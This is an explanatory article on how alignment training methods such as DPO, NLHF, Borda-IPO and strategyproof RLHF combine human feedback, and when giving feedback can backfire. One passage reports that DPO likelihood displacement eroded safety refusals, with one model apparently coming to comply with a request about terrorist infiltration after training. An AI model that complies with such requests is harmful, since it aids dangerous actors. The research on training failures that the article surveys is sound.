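At β = 1, x and z are equally likely after the first ten people's ballots only if the starting model gives z about 51 times as often as x. If y is close to zero, z starts at 98.1 per cent and x at 1.9 per cent. The newcomer's ballot lowers x's chance even when y is not close to zero, as long as y starts out less than about 15 times as likely as x. This allows y a starting chance of up to 22 per cent.

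At β = 0.1, the starting model must make z about 1.3 × 10^17 times as likely as x and give y a probability below roughly two in a million.

The effect is small or reversed when the starting probabilities are less lopsided. If x and z start out equally likely and y is negligible, the newcomer's ballot lowers x's chance from 98.1 to 97.7 per cent at β = 1, and by far less at β = 0.1. If all three answers start out equally likely, the newcomer's ballot raises x's chance from 90.3 to 91.2 per cent at β = 1.

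A factor of 10^17 is plausible because a language model builds an answer from small pieces of text, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The probabilities of two long answers to the same prompt can therefore differ by many orders of magnitude. Using two open models, Holliday and colleagues measured gaps larger than 10^17 between answers in the CoVal dataset. However, they rescale the probabilities of a short list of answers to add up to one and leave out everything else the model might write. If the model rarely gives any answer on the list, a fall from 50 to 11 per cent of the list's total probability changes few of its replies.

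The theorem is that DPO violates both positive and negative involvement for every β. The published proof needs only four people. Three rank the answers acb, cab and cba, and a fourth joins with abc, which lowers the ratio of a's strength to b's from about 3.14 to exactly 3. If c's starting probability is close enough to zero, a's probability must then fall, because a ratio that shrinks still shrinks after being raised to any positive power. When a and b start with equal probability, a loses less than 1 percentage point at β = 1. Reversing all the rankings proves the violation of negative involvement, in which someone who ranks a last makes a more likely.

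### What the proofs say about NLHF

NLHF has no fixed strengths. It starts from the margin between each pair of answers, which is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. The trained model satisfies

π(x) = ρ(x) × exp(M(x)/(2τ)) / Z,

where M(x) is x's average margin against an answer drawn from the trained model itself, and τ is the price of moving away from the reference distribution. Because π appears on both sides, every answer's chance depends on how often the model gives the others.

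Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that NLHF without the penalty produces a maximal lottery. Holliday and colleagues added that NLHF with the penalty approaches the set of maximal lotteries as τ shrinks to zero. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984.

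In the earlier ten-person cycle, one extra ABC ballot left A and C with 40 per cent each and B with 20. A group that abstains can have a larger effect in the opposite direction. If two of the four people who rank ABC abstain, B rises to 50 per cent and A and C fall to 25 each, according to the formula that Pásztor and colleagues give for such cycles. The two abstainers are better off if they value B more than the average of A and C.

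#### Monotonicity

Maximal lotteries can make an answer less likely when it gains support. Suppose eleven people rank three answers from best to worst. Three rank them ABC, three BCA, four CAB and one BAC. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 7 to 4, so each answer is chosen with probability one third. If the person who ranked BAC switches to ABC, A beats B by 8 to 3 and the other two margins stay the same. The wider margin between A and B raises the probability of C, the answer this person likes least, to 45 per cent and lowers that of A to 27 per cent.

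With a large enough penalty, NLHF cannot do this. Holliday and colleagues proved that it satisfies monotonicity exactly when τ is at least 3/8, or at least 1/8 if everyone ranks all the answers, with ties allowed. Moving x up has a direct effect, which helps x, and an indirect one, because it changes how often the model gives the other answers and so changes everyone's average margin. The indirect effect is at most K/(8τ) times as strong as the direct one, in a rough version of the argument, where K is the largest possible size of

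m(x,y) + m(y,z) − m(x,z),

and m stands for the margin. One person's consistent ranking can never push this sum beyond 1, and neither can an average of such rankings. If different people judge different pairs, however, all of those who judged a pair may agree and the three verdicts may still form a cycle, which makes the sum 3. Feedback in the form of scattered two-answer comparisons therefore needs the higher threshold.

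Published experiments used far smaller values. Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results for 0.008. Pásztor and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with the same kind of method and chose 0.001 because it gave the highest preference rate over the starting model.

The formula shows why developers might avoid a large τ. Suppose there are two answers and everyone prefers A. NLHF multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/(2τ)), which is 3.8 at τ = 3/8 and 55 at τ = 1/8. If the model starts out giving A 1 per cent of the time, it ends up giving A 4 per cent of the time at τ = 3/8 and 36 per cent at τ = 1/8. At τ = 0.008 it gives A practically always. A penalty strong enough to guarantee monotonicity can thus stop the model from learning a preference that everyone shares. Below the threshold, a failure is possible for some combination of rankings and starting model,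 but the threshold doesn't measure how often failures occur.

#### Involvement and the order of training

Holliday and colleagues proved that NLHF violates both positive and negative involvement for every value of τ, even when everyone submits a complete ranking and the starting model gives all the answers equally often. DPO needs a starting model that gives some answers more often than others to violate them.

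The model NLHF produces also depends on the order of training. Suppose the model starts out giving A, B and C equally often. One batch of feedback comes from three people who rank ABC, BCA and CAB, and another from one person who ranks ABC. If the batch of three comes first, it leaves the model unchanged, so the final model is the one the single ballot would produce alone. If the single ballot comes first, the batch of three changes the result, because the answers are no longer equally likely. DPO gives the same model in either order, since each batch multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that does not depend on the other batch. With NLHF, a user's effect on the final model can depend on when they give feedback.

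### When a lower chance for the favourite is a loss

An involvement failure does not always mean that the user would rather have abstained, because the chances of the other answers change too.

In the DPO example, voting would leave almost any user with the newcomer's ranking worse off. Because y is negligible, all the probability taken from x goes to z, the newcomer's second choice. The ballot also makes y rarer, but y was already so rare that this could make up for the loss only if the newcomer valued x and z almost equally and thought y vastly worse than both. Voting can help when y is more common. If y starts at its limit of 22 per cent with β = 1, the ballot leaves x's chance at 30 per cent and lowers y's from 40 to 33, so the newcomer gains. Just below that limit, x's chance falls slightly, but most users with this ranking would still be better off for having voted.

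The NLHF proof contains an even clearer case. Two people rank four answers acbd, and a third joins with adbc. Everyone puts a first. At τ = 0.5, with all four answers equally likely at the start, the formula gives these chances, in the newcomer's order of preference:

| Answer | Chance without the newcomer | Chance with the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| a (first choice) | 48.5% | 47.6% |
| d | 12.0% | 15.5% |
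| b | 15.9% | 17.3% |
| c (last choice) | 23.6% | 19.6% |

The newcomer's ballot makes the contest among b, c and d closer. As a result, b and d together gain more than c loses, and the difference comes from a. This violates positive involvement, since a is the newcomer's favourite. But a loses only about 1 percentage point, while c, their least favourite, loses 4. Voting hurts the newcomer only if the difference in value between a and d is more than about three-quarters of the difference between a and c. Someone who cares only about getting a is worse off for voting, and someone whose four answers are evenly spaced in value is better off.

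The newcomer also comes out ahead by the measure that Brandl and colleagues used in their participation proof for maximal lotteries. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) calls this measure pairwise comparison. By the newcomer's ranking, an answer drawn from the model trained with their ballot beats one drawn from the other model 35 per cent of the time and loses 33 per cent of the time. The proof shows that taking part in NLHF without its penalty is safe by this measure, even when NLHF violates involvement. But the measure counts only how often one answer beats another, not by how much, so it is a poor guide for a user who finds one of the answers dangerous or useless. The proof also doesn't cover NLHF with the penalty, which is the version developers use.

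Holliday and colleagues describe two ways to react to such failures: to worry only if they are frequent, or to take even rare ones as evidence that the rule combines preferences on a bad principle. They don't conclude that developers should abandon either method. How often the failures happen and how large they are matter more to a user deciding whether to withhold feedback than the principle behind the rule. Developers have some reason to react in the second way to DPO, because the example depends on the extra weight DPO gives to surprising judgements, which is a general feature of how it fits the data.

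### A Borda rule that rewards taking part

Holliday and colleagues also describe a rule that passes both involvement tests. It replaces the fitted strengths with Borda scores:

π(x) = ρ(x) × exp(η × B(x)) / Z.

Here η is a fixed positive number that sets how much each point counts. When people skip a comparison or call it a tie, each of the two answers gets half a point. The paper calls the rule proportional Borda.

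With m answers, a newcomer who ranks x first gives it m − 1 points and every other answer at most m − 2. This multiplies the odds of x against each rival by at least e^η, whatever the starting model, so x's chance cannot fall. In the example with ten people, the newcomer's ballot raises x's chance from 50 to 55 per cent at η = 0.2.

A newcomer who ranks every answer gets a stronger guarantee. Their ballot multiplies the weight of their last choice by 1, the next one up by e^η, the one above that by e^(2η), and so on. This shifts probability up their ranking at every level, so the new lottery dominates the old one, as strong participation requires.

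To train a model this way, a developer can use a loss that Holliday and colleagues call Borda-IPO. It adapts IPO, an existing relative of DPO that uses squared errors. For each pair of answers the loss is

( log(π(x)/ρ(x)) − log(π(y)/ρ(y)) − η × (B(x) − B(y)) )²,

and the total is the sum over all pairs. The total is zero only when the model matches the proportional Borda formula. The developer first goes through the data once to add up the Borda scores and then trains much as with ordinary IPO.

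Ordinary IPO lacks the guarantee, although it also produces a proportional Borda distribution when everyone ranks everything. Its η is 1/(τmn), where n is the number of people and τ is again the strength of the pull towards the starting model, so each new person reduces the weight of every point. In the example, x leads z by 17 points among ten people, or 1.7 per person. The newcomer adds only 1 point, so the lead per person drops to 1.64. At τ = 0.1, x's chance falls from 50 to 45 per cent. The same dilution occurs when a developer maximises average reported welfare minus a KL penalty.

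A fixed η also has a drawback, because a developer would have to choose a smaller value for a larger dataset. If 1,000 people answer in the same proportions as the first ten, x leads z by 1,700 points, and at η = 0.2 the scores outweigh any plausible starting model. The guarantee still holds if the developer sets η before collecting feedback, but not if η shrinks automatically with each response.

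Like Borda, the rule can also pass over a majority's favourite. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so proportional Borda favours red from an even start, although three of the five people like blue best. With four or more answers, similar failures are unavoidable for any method that satisfies strong participation, because the lottery theorem of Brandt and colleagues shows that no such method always picks the Condorcet winner.

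## Proofs about models that generalise from one comparison to other answers

The proofs about DPO and NLHF on a fixed list assume that each answer's probability can change freely. In a real language model, all answers depend on the same parameters, so a comparison between two answers also changes the scores of others that share their features. An honest comparison can therefore hurt the person who makes it through this generalisation, as well as through the involvement failures that occur without it.

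### A comparison that lowers the winner's own score

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, show the problem with three answers and two features. A linear reward model describes each answer by a list of numbers, its embedding, and scores it by

r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the answer's features and training chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. Answer A has the embedding (1, 0), B has (2, 0) and C has (0, 1). To make this concrete, suppose the first feature counts jokes and the second counts factual errors. A then has one joke, B has two, and C has no jokes but one error.

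A user reports that A is better than B. The two differ only in their jokes, so the model can put A ahead only by lowering w₁. But A's score is w₁, so it falls too, while C's score, w₂, doesn't change. The report therefore raises A's score relative to B's but lowers it relative to that of C, an answer the user never judged.

Suppose the weights start at zero, and training adds a penalty of (w₁² + w₂²)/2 to the Bradley–Terry loss to keep them small. The comparison lowers w₁ to −0.40, which gives A a score of −0.40, B −0.80 and C 0. The user ranks A first, B second and C third. The table shows the model's probabilities after training, assuming they were equal before training and β = 1.

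| What the user reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Only A over B | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| All three comparisons | 37% | 47% | 16% |

This user gets a better lottery by staying silent than by reporting the single comparison, whatever their utilities. So when a model generalises, even choosing a favourite over another answer can leave a user worse off. The harm is much larger at β = 0.1, where the single comparison raises the probability of C, the user's last choice, to 98 per cent. Reporting all three comparisons would have helped at β = 1, but the user can't do that in a product that shows only A and B.

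Fageot and colleagues write that people who have to use such a model might want to remove their data from it, because their truthful reports made it worse. They add that this may discourage people from reporting their preferences or lead them to report tactically. They did not test whether users behave this way.

A short calculation shows when a first comparison backfires. Define the overlap of two answers as the sum of the products of their matching features. The comparison changes the winner's score in proportion to

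(overlap of A with itself) − (overlap of A with B),

which is 1 − 2 = −1 here. The winner's score falls when the loser has more of what the two have in common.

### When a model can generalise safely

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies monotonicity when every answer has its own score. Fageot and colleagues proved this for scores, and *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proved it for probabilities. But such a model does not generalise to answers that nobody has compared, and leaves their scores at zero.

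Fageot and colleagues' main result is that a linear model can generalise and still be monotone if its features form what they call a diffusion embedding. The definition uses a square matrix of the overlaps between all pairs of answers, with the same positive number added to each answer's overlap with itself. Whatever that number is, the inverse of the matrix must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each row of the inverse must have a positive sum.

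Under this condition, score changes spread between similar answers as heat spreads through connected objects. A comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and part of each change spreads to answers that resemble either one. Other answers' scores can rise too, but none can rise more than the winner's, so the winner's probability cannot fall under the exact training formula.

In the simplest case, each answer belongs to exactly one category, which researchers call one-hot encoding. Fageot and colleagues use YouTube videos sorted by channel. A video's score is its channel's score plus an adjustment of its own. If a user prefers a video to one from another channel, the score of the winner's channel rises, which also raises the scores of the channel's other videos. If both videos come from the same channel, the channel's score cancels out and only the individual adjustments change.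 The winner's score never falls in either case, because one video can't belong to a channel twice as much as another, whereas B has twice as many jokes as A.

Most embeddings don't have this structure. Fageot and colleagues generated random ones with 2 to 15 answers and 1 to 15 features, and tested whether monotonicity held for every possible set of comparisons. Monotonicity was likely to hold when there were many features per answer, and rarely held when answers far outnumbered features. With a single feature, for example, monotonicity is guaranteed for two answers only if their values have opposite signs, which happens half the time. It can't be guaranteed for three or more answers, because at least two of them must share a sign.

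Giving each answer its own extra feature made monotonicity much more common. In the joke example, such a feature increases A's overlap with itself but not A's overlap with B, so a large enough one stops A's score from falling. The guarantee need not make a model less accurate. In simulations with 20 answers, the version with categories needed far fewer comparisons than plain Bradley–Terry to reach the same error, although the simulated preferences were designed to follow the categories.

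A language model can write far more answers than it has features, so the random experiments suggest that it will not be monotone in general. An embedding fails the test if there is a single bad case among all possible datasets, so the experiments do not show how often a real comparison backfires.

### When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely

Experiments on language models have found the same effect in DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Training widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer while the probability of the preferred one falls. They trained three small open models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to 1 per cent at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words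 whose probability rose most.

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is not always harmful. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 99 to 3 per cent, but much of the lost probability went to the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. They call such cases benign, and use "catastrophic" for cases where an answer with the opposite meaning becomes more likely.

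Their explanation resembles the joke example. "No" and "Never" have similar representations inside the network, so most of what they share cancels out when training pushes one up and the other down. What remains can point towards a third word. For longer answers, the team scored the risk as the preferred answer's overlap with the rejected answer minus its overlap with itself. This is the expression that gave −1 for answer A, but with the sign reversed and the network's representations in place of jokes and errors. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also attributes the effect to spillover between answers with similar meanings, and finds that one training step works as intended when the answers are unrelated.

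Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case from the same work in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training. Removing the comparisons with the highest similarity scores prevented the loss of refusals, so in this setting a developer got a safer model by discarding honest judgements between similar answers.

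Displacement also has a cause besides similarity. DPO's loss contains only the answers that people compared, and Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss follows from an objective that penalises changes to those answers alone. If t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the answer's share of the KL penalty is proportional to t log t, which is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. When some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as the compared ones, every optimum of the restricted objective cuts each compared answer to at most 1/e of its old probability. Pipano and colleagues replaced the penalty with one that is smallest at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. In their tests on summaries of Reddit posts, the new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as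 DPO.

The single-prompt experiments come close to testing withholding, because the model before DPO is the one a lone user would have had without giving feedback. A user who wanted "No" and got "Yes" after training would have been better off giving none. With a large dataset, comparing the model before and after training does not isolate one person's effect, since other people's comparisons may have caused a fall in the preferred answer's score. Bareilles and colleagues instead looked at individual training steps, using six Llama models and a standard preference dataset. They found that the preferred answer's score sometimes fell after a step and the rejected answer's sometimes rose.

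They also proved a weaker guarantee, local pairwise monotonicity, that DPO does satisfy. Suppose training has settled at a strict minimum of the loss, and a new comparison enters with a tiny weight ε. The gap between the winner's score and the loser's then changes by approximately

ε × k × gᵀH⁻¹g.

Here k is the probability the model gave to the opposite judgement, g measures how the gap changes with each parameter, and H is the curvature of the loss. At a strict minimum, the last factor is positive unless g is zero, so the gap grows. An honest comparison therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but both can still lose probability to a third, as A and B did to C. Bareilles and colleagues think it unlikely that language models can guarantee an increase in the preferred answer's own probability, and warn that without this guarantee, annotators may have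 a reason to misreport.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

In the last row of the joke table, the model gives B more often than A, although its only user prefers A. Weights of −1 and −3 would have ranked all three answers correctly, but the penalty kept the weights small, and getting C's two comparisons right reduced the loss more than putting A and B in the right order.

Disagreement between people can have the same effect without any penalty. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many other convex losses, can rank two answers against a unanimous preference. This can happen even if everyone compares every pair and each person's own ranking fits a linear model perfectly. Their construction has six answers, but four are enough:

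| Answer | Features | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 0.87 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 0.54 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 |
| S | (−0.01, 0.01) | −0.001 |

Two-thirds of the people rank the four answers PQSR and one-third rank them SRQP. Everyone prefers S to R, yet the model scores R higher. The disagreement over P and Q largely determines the best-fitting weights, which are about 0.33 and 0.21. R and S are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

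Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the weights to a limited budget. Disputes stop the weights from growing, and comparisons between very different answers, or of a very common kind, have the most influence on how they are divided. They also proved that the problem persists for more flexible models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, though their examples need more answers as the model grows. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, found that richer features have a drawback. When a model can tell more answers apart, there are also more circular majorities, which no single score can fit.

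The reversal in the example is harmless, because a score difference of 0.001 hardly changes how often the model gives either answer. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how common reversals are in real rankings from the Habermas Machine project, where groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of the other majority preferences. Their own method reduced these figures to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. It treats each preference as a constraint, adjusts each statement's score slightly so that all the constraints can hold, and penalises the linear part of the score for every constraint it fails to meet without the adjustments. Both models were tested on the rankings they were trained on, so these rates don't show how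 either method handles new statements.

Hollender and Kraiczy found that developers can instead fix the problem by changing the data. Training with the ordinary loss produces a model that agrees with every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the compared answers always differ by the same amount. A developer can equalise the differences by rescaling them, but covering every direction may require new comparisons. Even under these conditions, the model can still contradict majority preferences.

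None of these reversals is itself a participation failure, because each concerns a single dataset to which everyone has already contributed. In the four-answer example, people who all prefer S would make the reversal worse by withholding the comparison that favours S over R, because S's score would fall from −0.0012 to −0.0019. Bareilles and colleagues proved that, for linear models, adding a comparison never shrinks the winner's lead over the loser, whatever the comparison's weight.

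Fixing the reversals can introduce participation failures. Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that never overrules a unanimous preference and otherwise ranks answers by how many others they beat head to head, as far as a linear score allows. When the features are rich enough to allow any ranking, this rule always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Moulin's theorem then implies that, with four or more answers, some users can get a better result by abstaining.

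## Models of users who weigh costs, knowledge and strategy

The proofs about voting rules and training methods assume that giving feedback takes no time or effort. They also count a rule as flawed even if only someone who knew everyone else's reports could benefit from staying silent. Real users spend time on ratings, seldom know what others have reported, and sometimes can't tell which answer is right. Economists and political scientists have modeled all three problems, and in their models staying silent can be sensible even when the aggregation rule has no flaw.

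### When a rating is not worth the effort

In the simplest model, a user rates an answer only if

p × B + D > C.

Here p is the chance that the rating changes the model, B is what the change is worth to the user, D is any satisfaction from rating, and C is the effort. Political scientists use the same inequality to explain turnout, with D as the sense of civic duty. In a large election, p is so small that even a slight effort outweighs the expected benefit, pB, which makes it puzzling that anyone votes. Meir (2025), in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, traces this puzzle back at least to Anthony Downs.

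Suppose a user values the effort of a click at 2 cents. In the earlier example of 10,000 users split 6,000 to 4,000 between A and B, one more supporter of B raised B's probability by about four thousandths of a percentage point. If the user gets no satisfaction from rating itself, getting B instead of A would have to be worth almost $500 to them to justify the click.

Those users disagree, so silence on one side helps the other. But silence can also hurt everyone. Suppose 10,000 users would each gain 10 cents from having the better of two versions of a chatbot, and voting takes 2 cents' worth of effort. The developer releases the version with more votes and flips a coin if there is a tie. Each user can pick out the better version 60 per cent of the time. The first vote raises the chance of getting it from 50 to 60 per cent, which is worth only 1 cent to the voter. Later votes are worth less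 to the people who cast them. Each user therefore does best by staying silent, whatever the others do, so nobody votes and the developer flips a coin. If everyone voted, the better version would almost certainly win, and each user would gain 5 cents for 2 cents of effort. Even with 101 voters, it would win 98 per cent of the time. Compared with a coin flip, that is worth $480 to all users together, for about $2 of effort.

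Majority voting between two options satisfies participation, so these users are not avoiding a no-show paradox. Meir points out that in almost all models of costly voting, only a tiny fraction of a large population votes, even under simple rules that satisfy participation. Proving that a training method satisfies participation would therefore not be enough to get people to give ratings.

Since p × B is usually tiny, most volunteered ratings probably depend on D. Harper, Li and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System*. In their model, rating films takes time but gives users better recommendations and can be fun. They surveyed 357 users in 2004 and compared the answers with how many films each user had rated. People who enjoyed rating more had rated more films, and those who found it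 more time-consuming had rated fewer. The estimated benefit of better recommendations had no statistically significant relationship with the number of ratings, although 92 per cent of users named recommendations among their top three reasons for using the site.

These MovieLens users were heavy users, with a median of 556 ratings each. Many refused to put a money value on a free service, so the measure of benefit was weak. MovieLens users have a much more direct reason to rate than people using a chatbot model that serves everyone, because each rating improves the rater's own recommendations.

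Small social signals can change how much people contribute. In a later experiment on the same site, Chen, Harper and colleagues (2009), in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, told users how many films the median user had rated. Users below the median increased their monthly ratings by 530 per cent, while those above it cut theirs by 62 per cent. *Good Question!* (2026) reports that anonymous upvotes on people's questions led them to contribute more to a knowledge platform, including by answering other people's questions.

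### A few keen raters decide for everyone

The effort and benefits of rating also affect who rates. *An Economic Approach to Consumer Product Ratings* (Beckett, 2013) models rational users who may abstain when rating takes effort. The sites in the model combine ratings, for example by averaging them. Suppose 99 ratings average 4 stars. A user who gives 1 star lowers the average by 0.03, while a user who gives 4 doesn't change it. If both want the average to match their own opinion and rating takes them equal effort, the unhappy user has more reason to rate.

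Meir argues that a small group of avid voters often decides for a silent majority. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, but A's supporters are less informed or find voting more burdensome. B wins if its supporters are more than one and a half times as likely to vote as A's, for example if 16 per cent of B's supporters vote and only 10 per cent of A's do. Everyone then gets B, including the people who did not vote.

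How much abstention matters depends on who abstains. In this example A is certain to win if less than 20 per cent of the population stays silent, whoever they are. If a random half of a population of one million votes, B's chance of winning is negligible. Chatbot feedback falls far short of the more than 80 per cent participation that would guarantee A's win. Meir's examples of turnout range from 73 per cent on US company boards to between 1 and 14 per cent in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Meta AI users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. At such low rates, the result depends almost entirely on whether the people who rate resemble those who don't.

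One of Meir's remedies is to ask a few randomly chosen people, since each then has a real chance of deciding the result and so a reason to take part. With three voters, the less popular option B wins about 35 per cent of the time, but with 101 only about 2 per cent. Another remedy is to let people delegate their votes, though Meir cites experiments in which too many did so and the results were poor. Meir objects that both remedies leave most people out of the decision, which is a serious drawback in politics but a smaller one in tuning a recommendation system. A chatbot developer could therefore reasonably survey a random sample of users instead of waiting for volunteers, although people in the sample can still ignore the question.

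### When silence lets better-informed people decide

Silence can also make the result better for everyone, including the person who stays silent. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one of them correct. One rater knows which it is and a second user has no idea. Both want the model to give the correct answer, and it will give whichever gets more votes, with a coin flip for a tie. If the second user abstains, the correct answer wins for certain. If they guess, they agree with the informed rater half the time. The other half of the time there is a tie, which the coin settles correctly only half the time. The correct answer's chance of winning is then

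0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) showed in *The Swing Voter's Curse* that this can happen in large elections, even when voting takes no time or effort. A vote matters only when the others are tied or nearly tied. Informed voters all support the right candidate, so a candidate who trails by a single vote is more likely to be the wrong one. An uninformed vote that creates a tie is therefore more likely to help the wrong candidate than the right one. Abstaining can be better even for a user who has an opinion. In the example with one informed rater, a second user who is right 90 per cent of the time would lower the correct answer's chance of winning from 100 to 95 per cent by voting.

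Fey and Kim (2000) found an error in the original proof and supplied a correct one in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*. Voters in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) adjusted in the direction the model predicts, though not completely.

*Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the model to people with different degrees of expertise. Many still abstain, even though all of them have at least a slight reason to favour one side. How much a user needs to know for their vote to help also depends on the number of other raters. If there is one other rater, who is right 90 per cent of the time, a user who is right 60 per cent of the time lowers the correct answer's chance from 90 to 75 per cent by voting. If there are two such raters and they judge independently, the same user raises it from 90 to 92 per cent, because their vote settles disagreements between the other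 two that would otherwise be decided by a coin toss.

Abstaining is also not always best for an uninformed user when some raters are biased. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be correct, one rater knows which is correct, and another always picks A. If the user abstains, the correct answer wins whenever it is A, but only half the time when it is B, because the vote is tied. That is 75 per cent overall. If the user always picks B, their vote cancels the biased one and the informed rater decides every time. But the user is then reporting a preference they don't have, which is a kind of lying.

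The model applies to questions with a correct answer that most users can't check, such as a drug dose or a legal deadline. Users who rate these answers by how confident they sound can outvote a pharmacist or a lawyer. The model also requires that better-informed people rate the same question and that the developer counts everyone equally. But many chatbot replies have only one reader, so if that user doesn't rate the reply, no expert does so instead, and the training method has to generalise from other ratings. On matters of taste, such as tone or length, users know their own preferences better than any expert, so withholding a rating only removes information.

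The argument also weakens when users want different things. Suppose some users want the more cautious of two medical answers and others want the bolder one, but they can't tell which is which. Kim and Fey (2005) found that in elections with opposed preferences like these, a candidate whom only a minority prefers can be almost certain to win, leaving up to two-thirds of voters dissatisfied.

Developers can reduce the need for users to withhold feedback by giving reliable raters more weight. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to choose that model's answers. This protects the data from careless clicks, but it could also reduce the weight of careful users who prefer the weaker model's style.

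### Why lying can pay when silence does not

A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by reporting falsely. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the model whose answers have the highest value to the worst-off labeller.

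In one example, the model will always give either answer a or answer b. Both labellers value a at 1/2, but labeller 1 values b at 3/4 and labeller 2 values b at 3/8. Labeller 1 can lie by giving comparisons that imply a value of 0 for a.

| What labeller 1 does | Lowest reported return from a | Lowest reported return from b | Answer chosen | Labeller 1's real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1/2 | 3/8 | a | 1/2 |
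| Lies | 0 | 3/8 | b | 3/4 |
| Stays silent | 1/2 | 3/8 | a | 1/2 |

Lying raises labeller 1's return from 1/2 to 3/4, but silence leaves it at 1/2 because labeller 2 alone would also get a. In the example for the second method, which maximises average welfare, labeller 1 also gets 3/4 by lying and 1/2 by either honesty or silence. Silence brings no gain in either example, which agrees with the earlier proofs that rules maximising total welfare or the welfare of the worst-off participant satisfy participation. A training method can therefore reward lying even when labellers gain nothing by withholding feedback.

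Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case in which one dishonest labeller leads the model to give an answer that is almost worthless to the group. All the other labellers mildly prefer option a to option b, which has a feature that nobody cares about. The dishonest labeller claims to care about that feature as strongly as the method allows. This outweighs everyone else's mild preferences combined, so the model gives b. In this setup, labellers can exaggerate by choosing one side more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

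Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method, meaning one that prevents all such lies, can in the worst case produce only 1/k of the best possible total welfare for k labellers. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a rule that always picks a definite winner and can choose among at least three options is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always gets their favourite. Suppose that voter's favourite is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, who would all get almost 1 from another answer. The rule then produces a total of 1 when it could have produced almost k. Choosing a labeller at random doesn't avoid the problem. If each has a different favourite and everyone likes the same second choice almost as much, the random labeller's favourite still pleases only one person.

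Participation has no such price. Maximising total reported welfare satisfies it and, if everyone is honest, also produces the best total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It works as follows:

1. Estimate from each labeller's comparisons how much weight they give to each feature of an answer.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
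3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The median limits exaggeration. If three people give length weights of −1, 0.5 and 2, the median is 0.5, and it stays there if the third person claims 100 instead of 2. With exact knowledge of the weights, the method is strategyproof. With estimated weights, the most a labeller can gain by lying is, with high probability, at most a constant times

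κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and κ is smaller when the labeller's comparisons cover more of what the model could do. Quadrupling n halves the bound.

With exact weights, the median rule also satisfies participation. If an honest user who wants more of a feature joins, the number of people on that side increases, so the median can't turn from positive to negative. Only the direction of each median matters here, whereas the earlier rule compared two answers' median grades and failed because the two medians could move by different amounts.

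This reasoning assumes that the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others, but a model can't easily be both brief and exhaustive. The method also needs a lot of data from each person, because the bound on lost welfare includes a term proportional to k√(d/n). The amount of data per person, n, has to grow faster than the square of the number of people, k, for the guarantee to improve as people join. That might be feasible for a small paid panel, but not for millions of users who each click once or twice.

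### Answering only some comparisons

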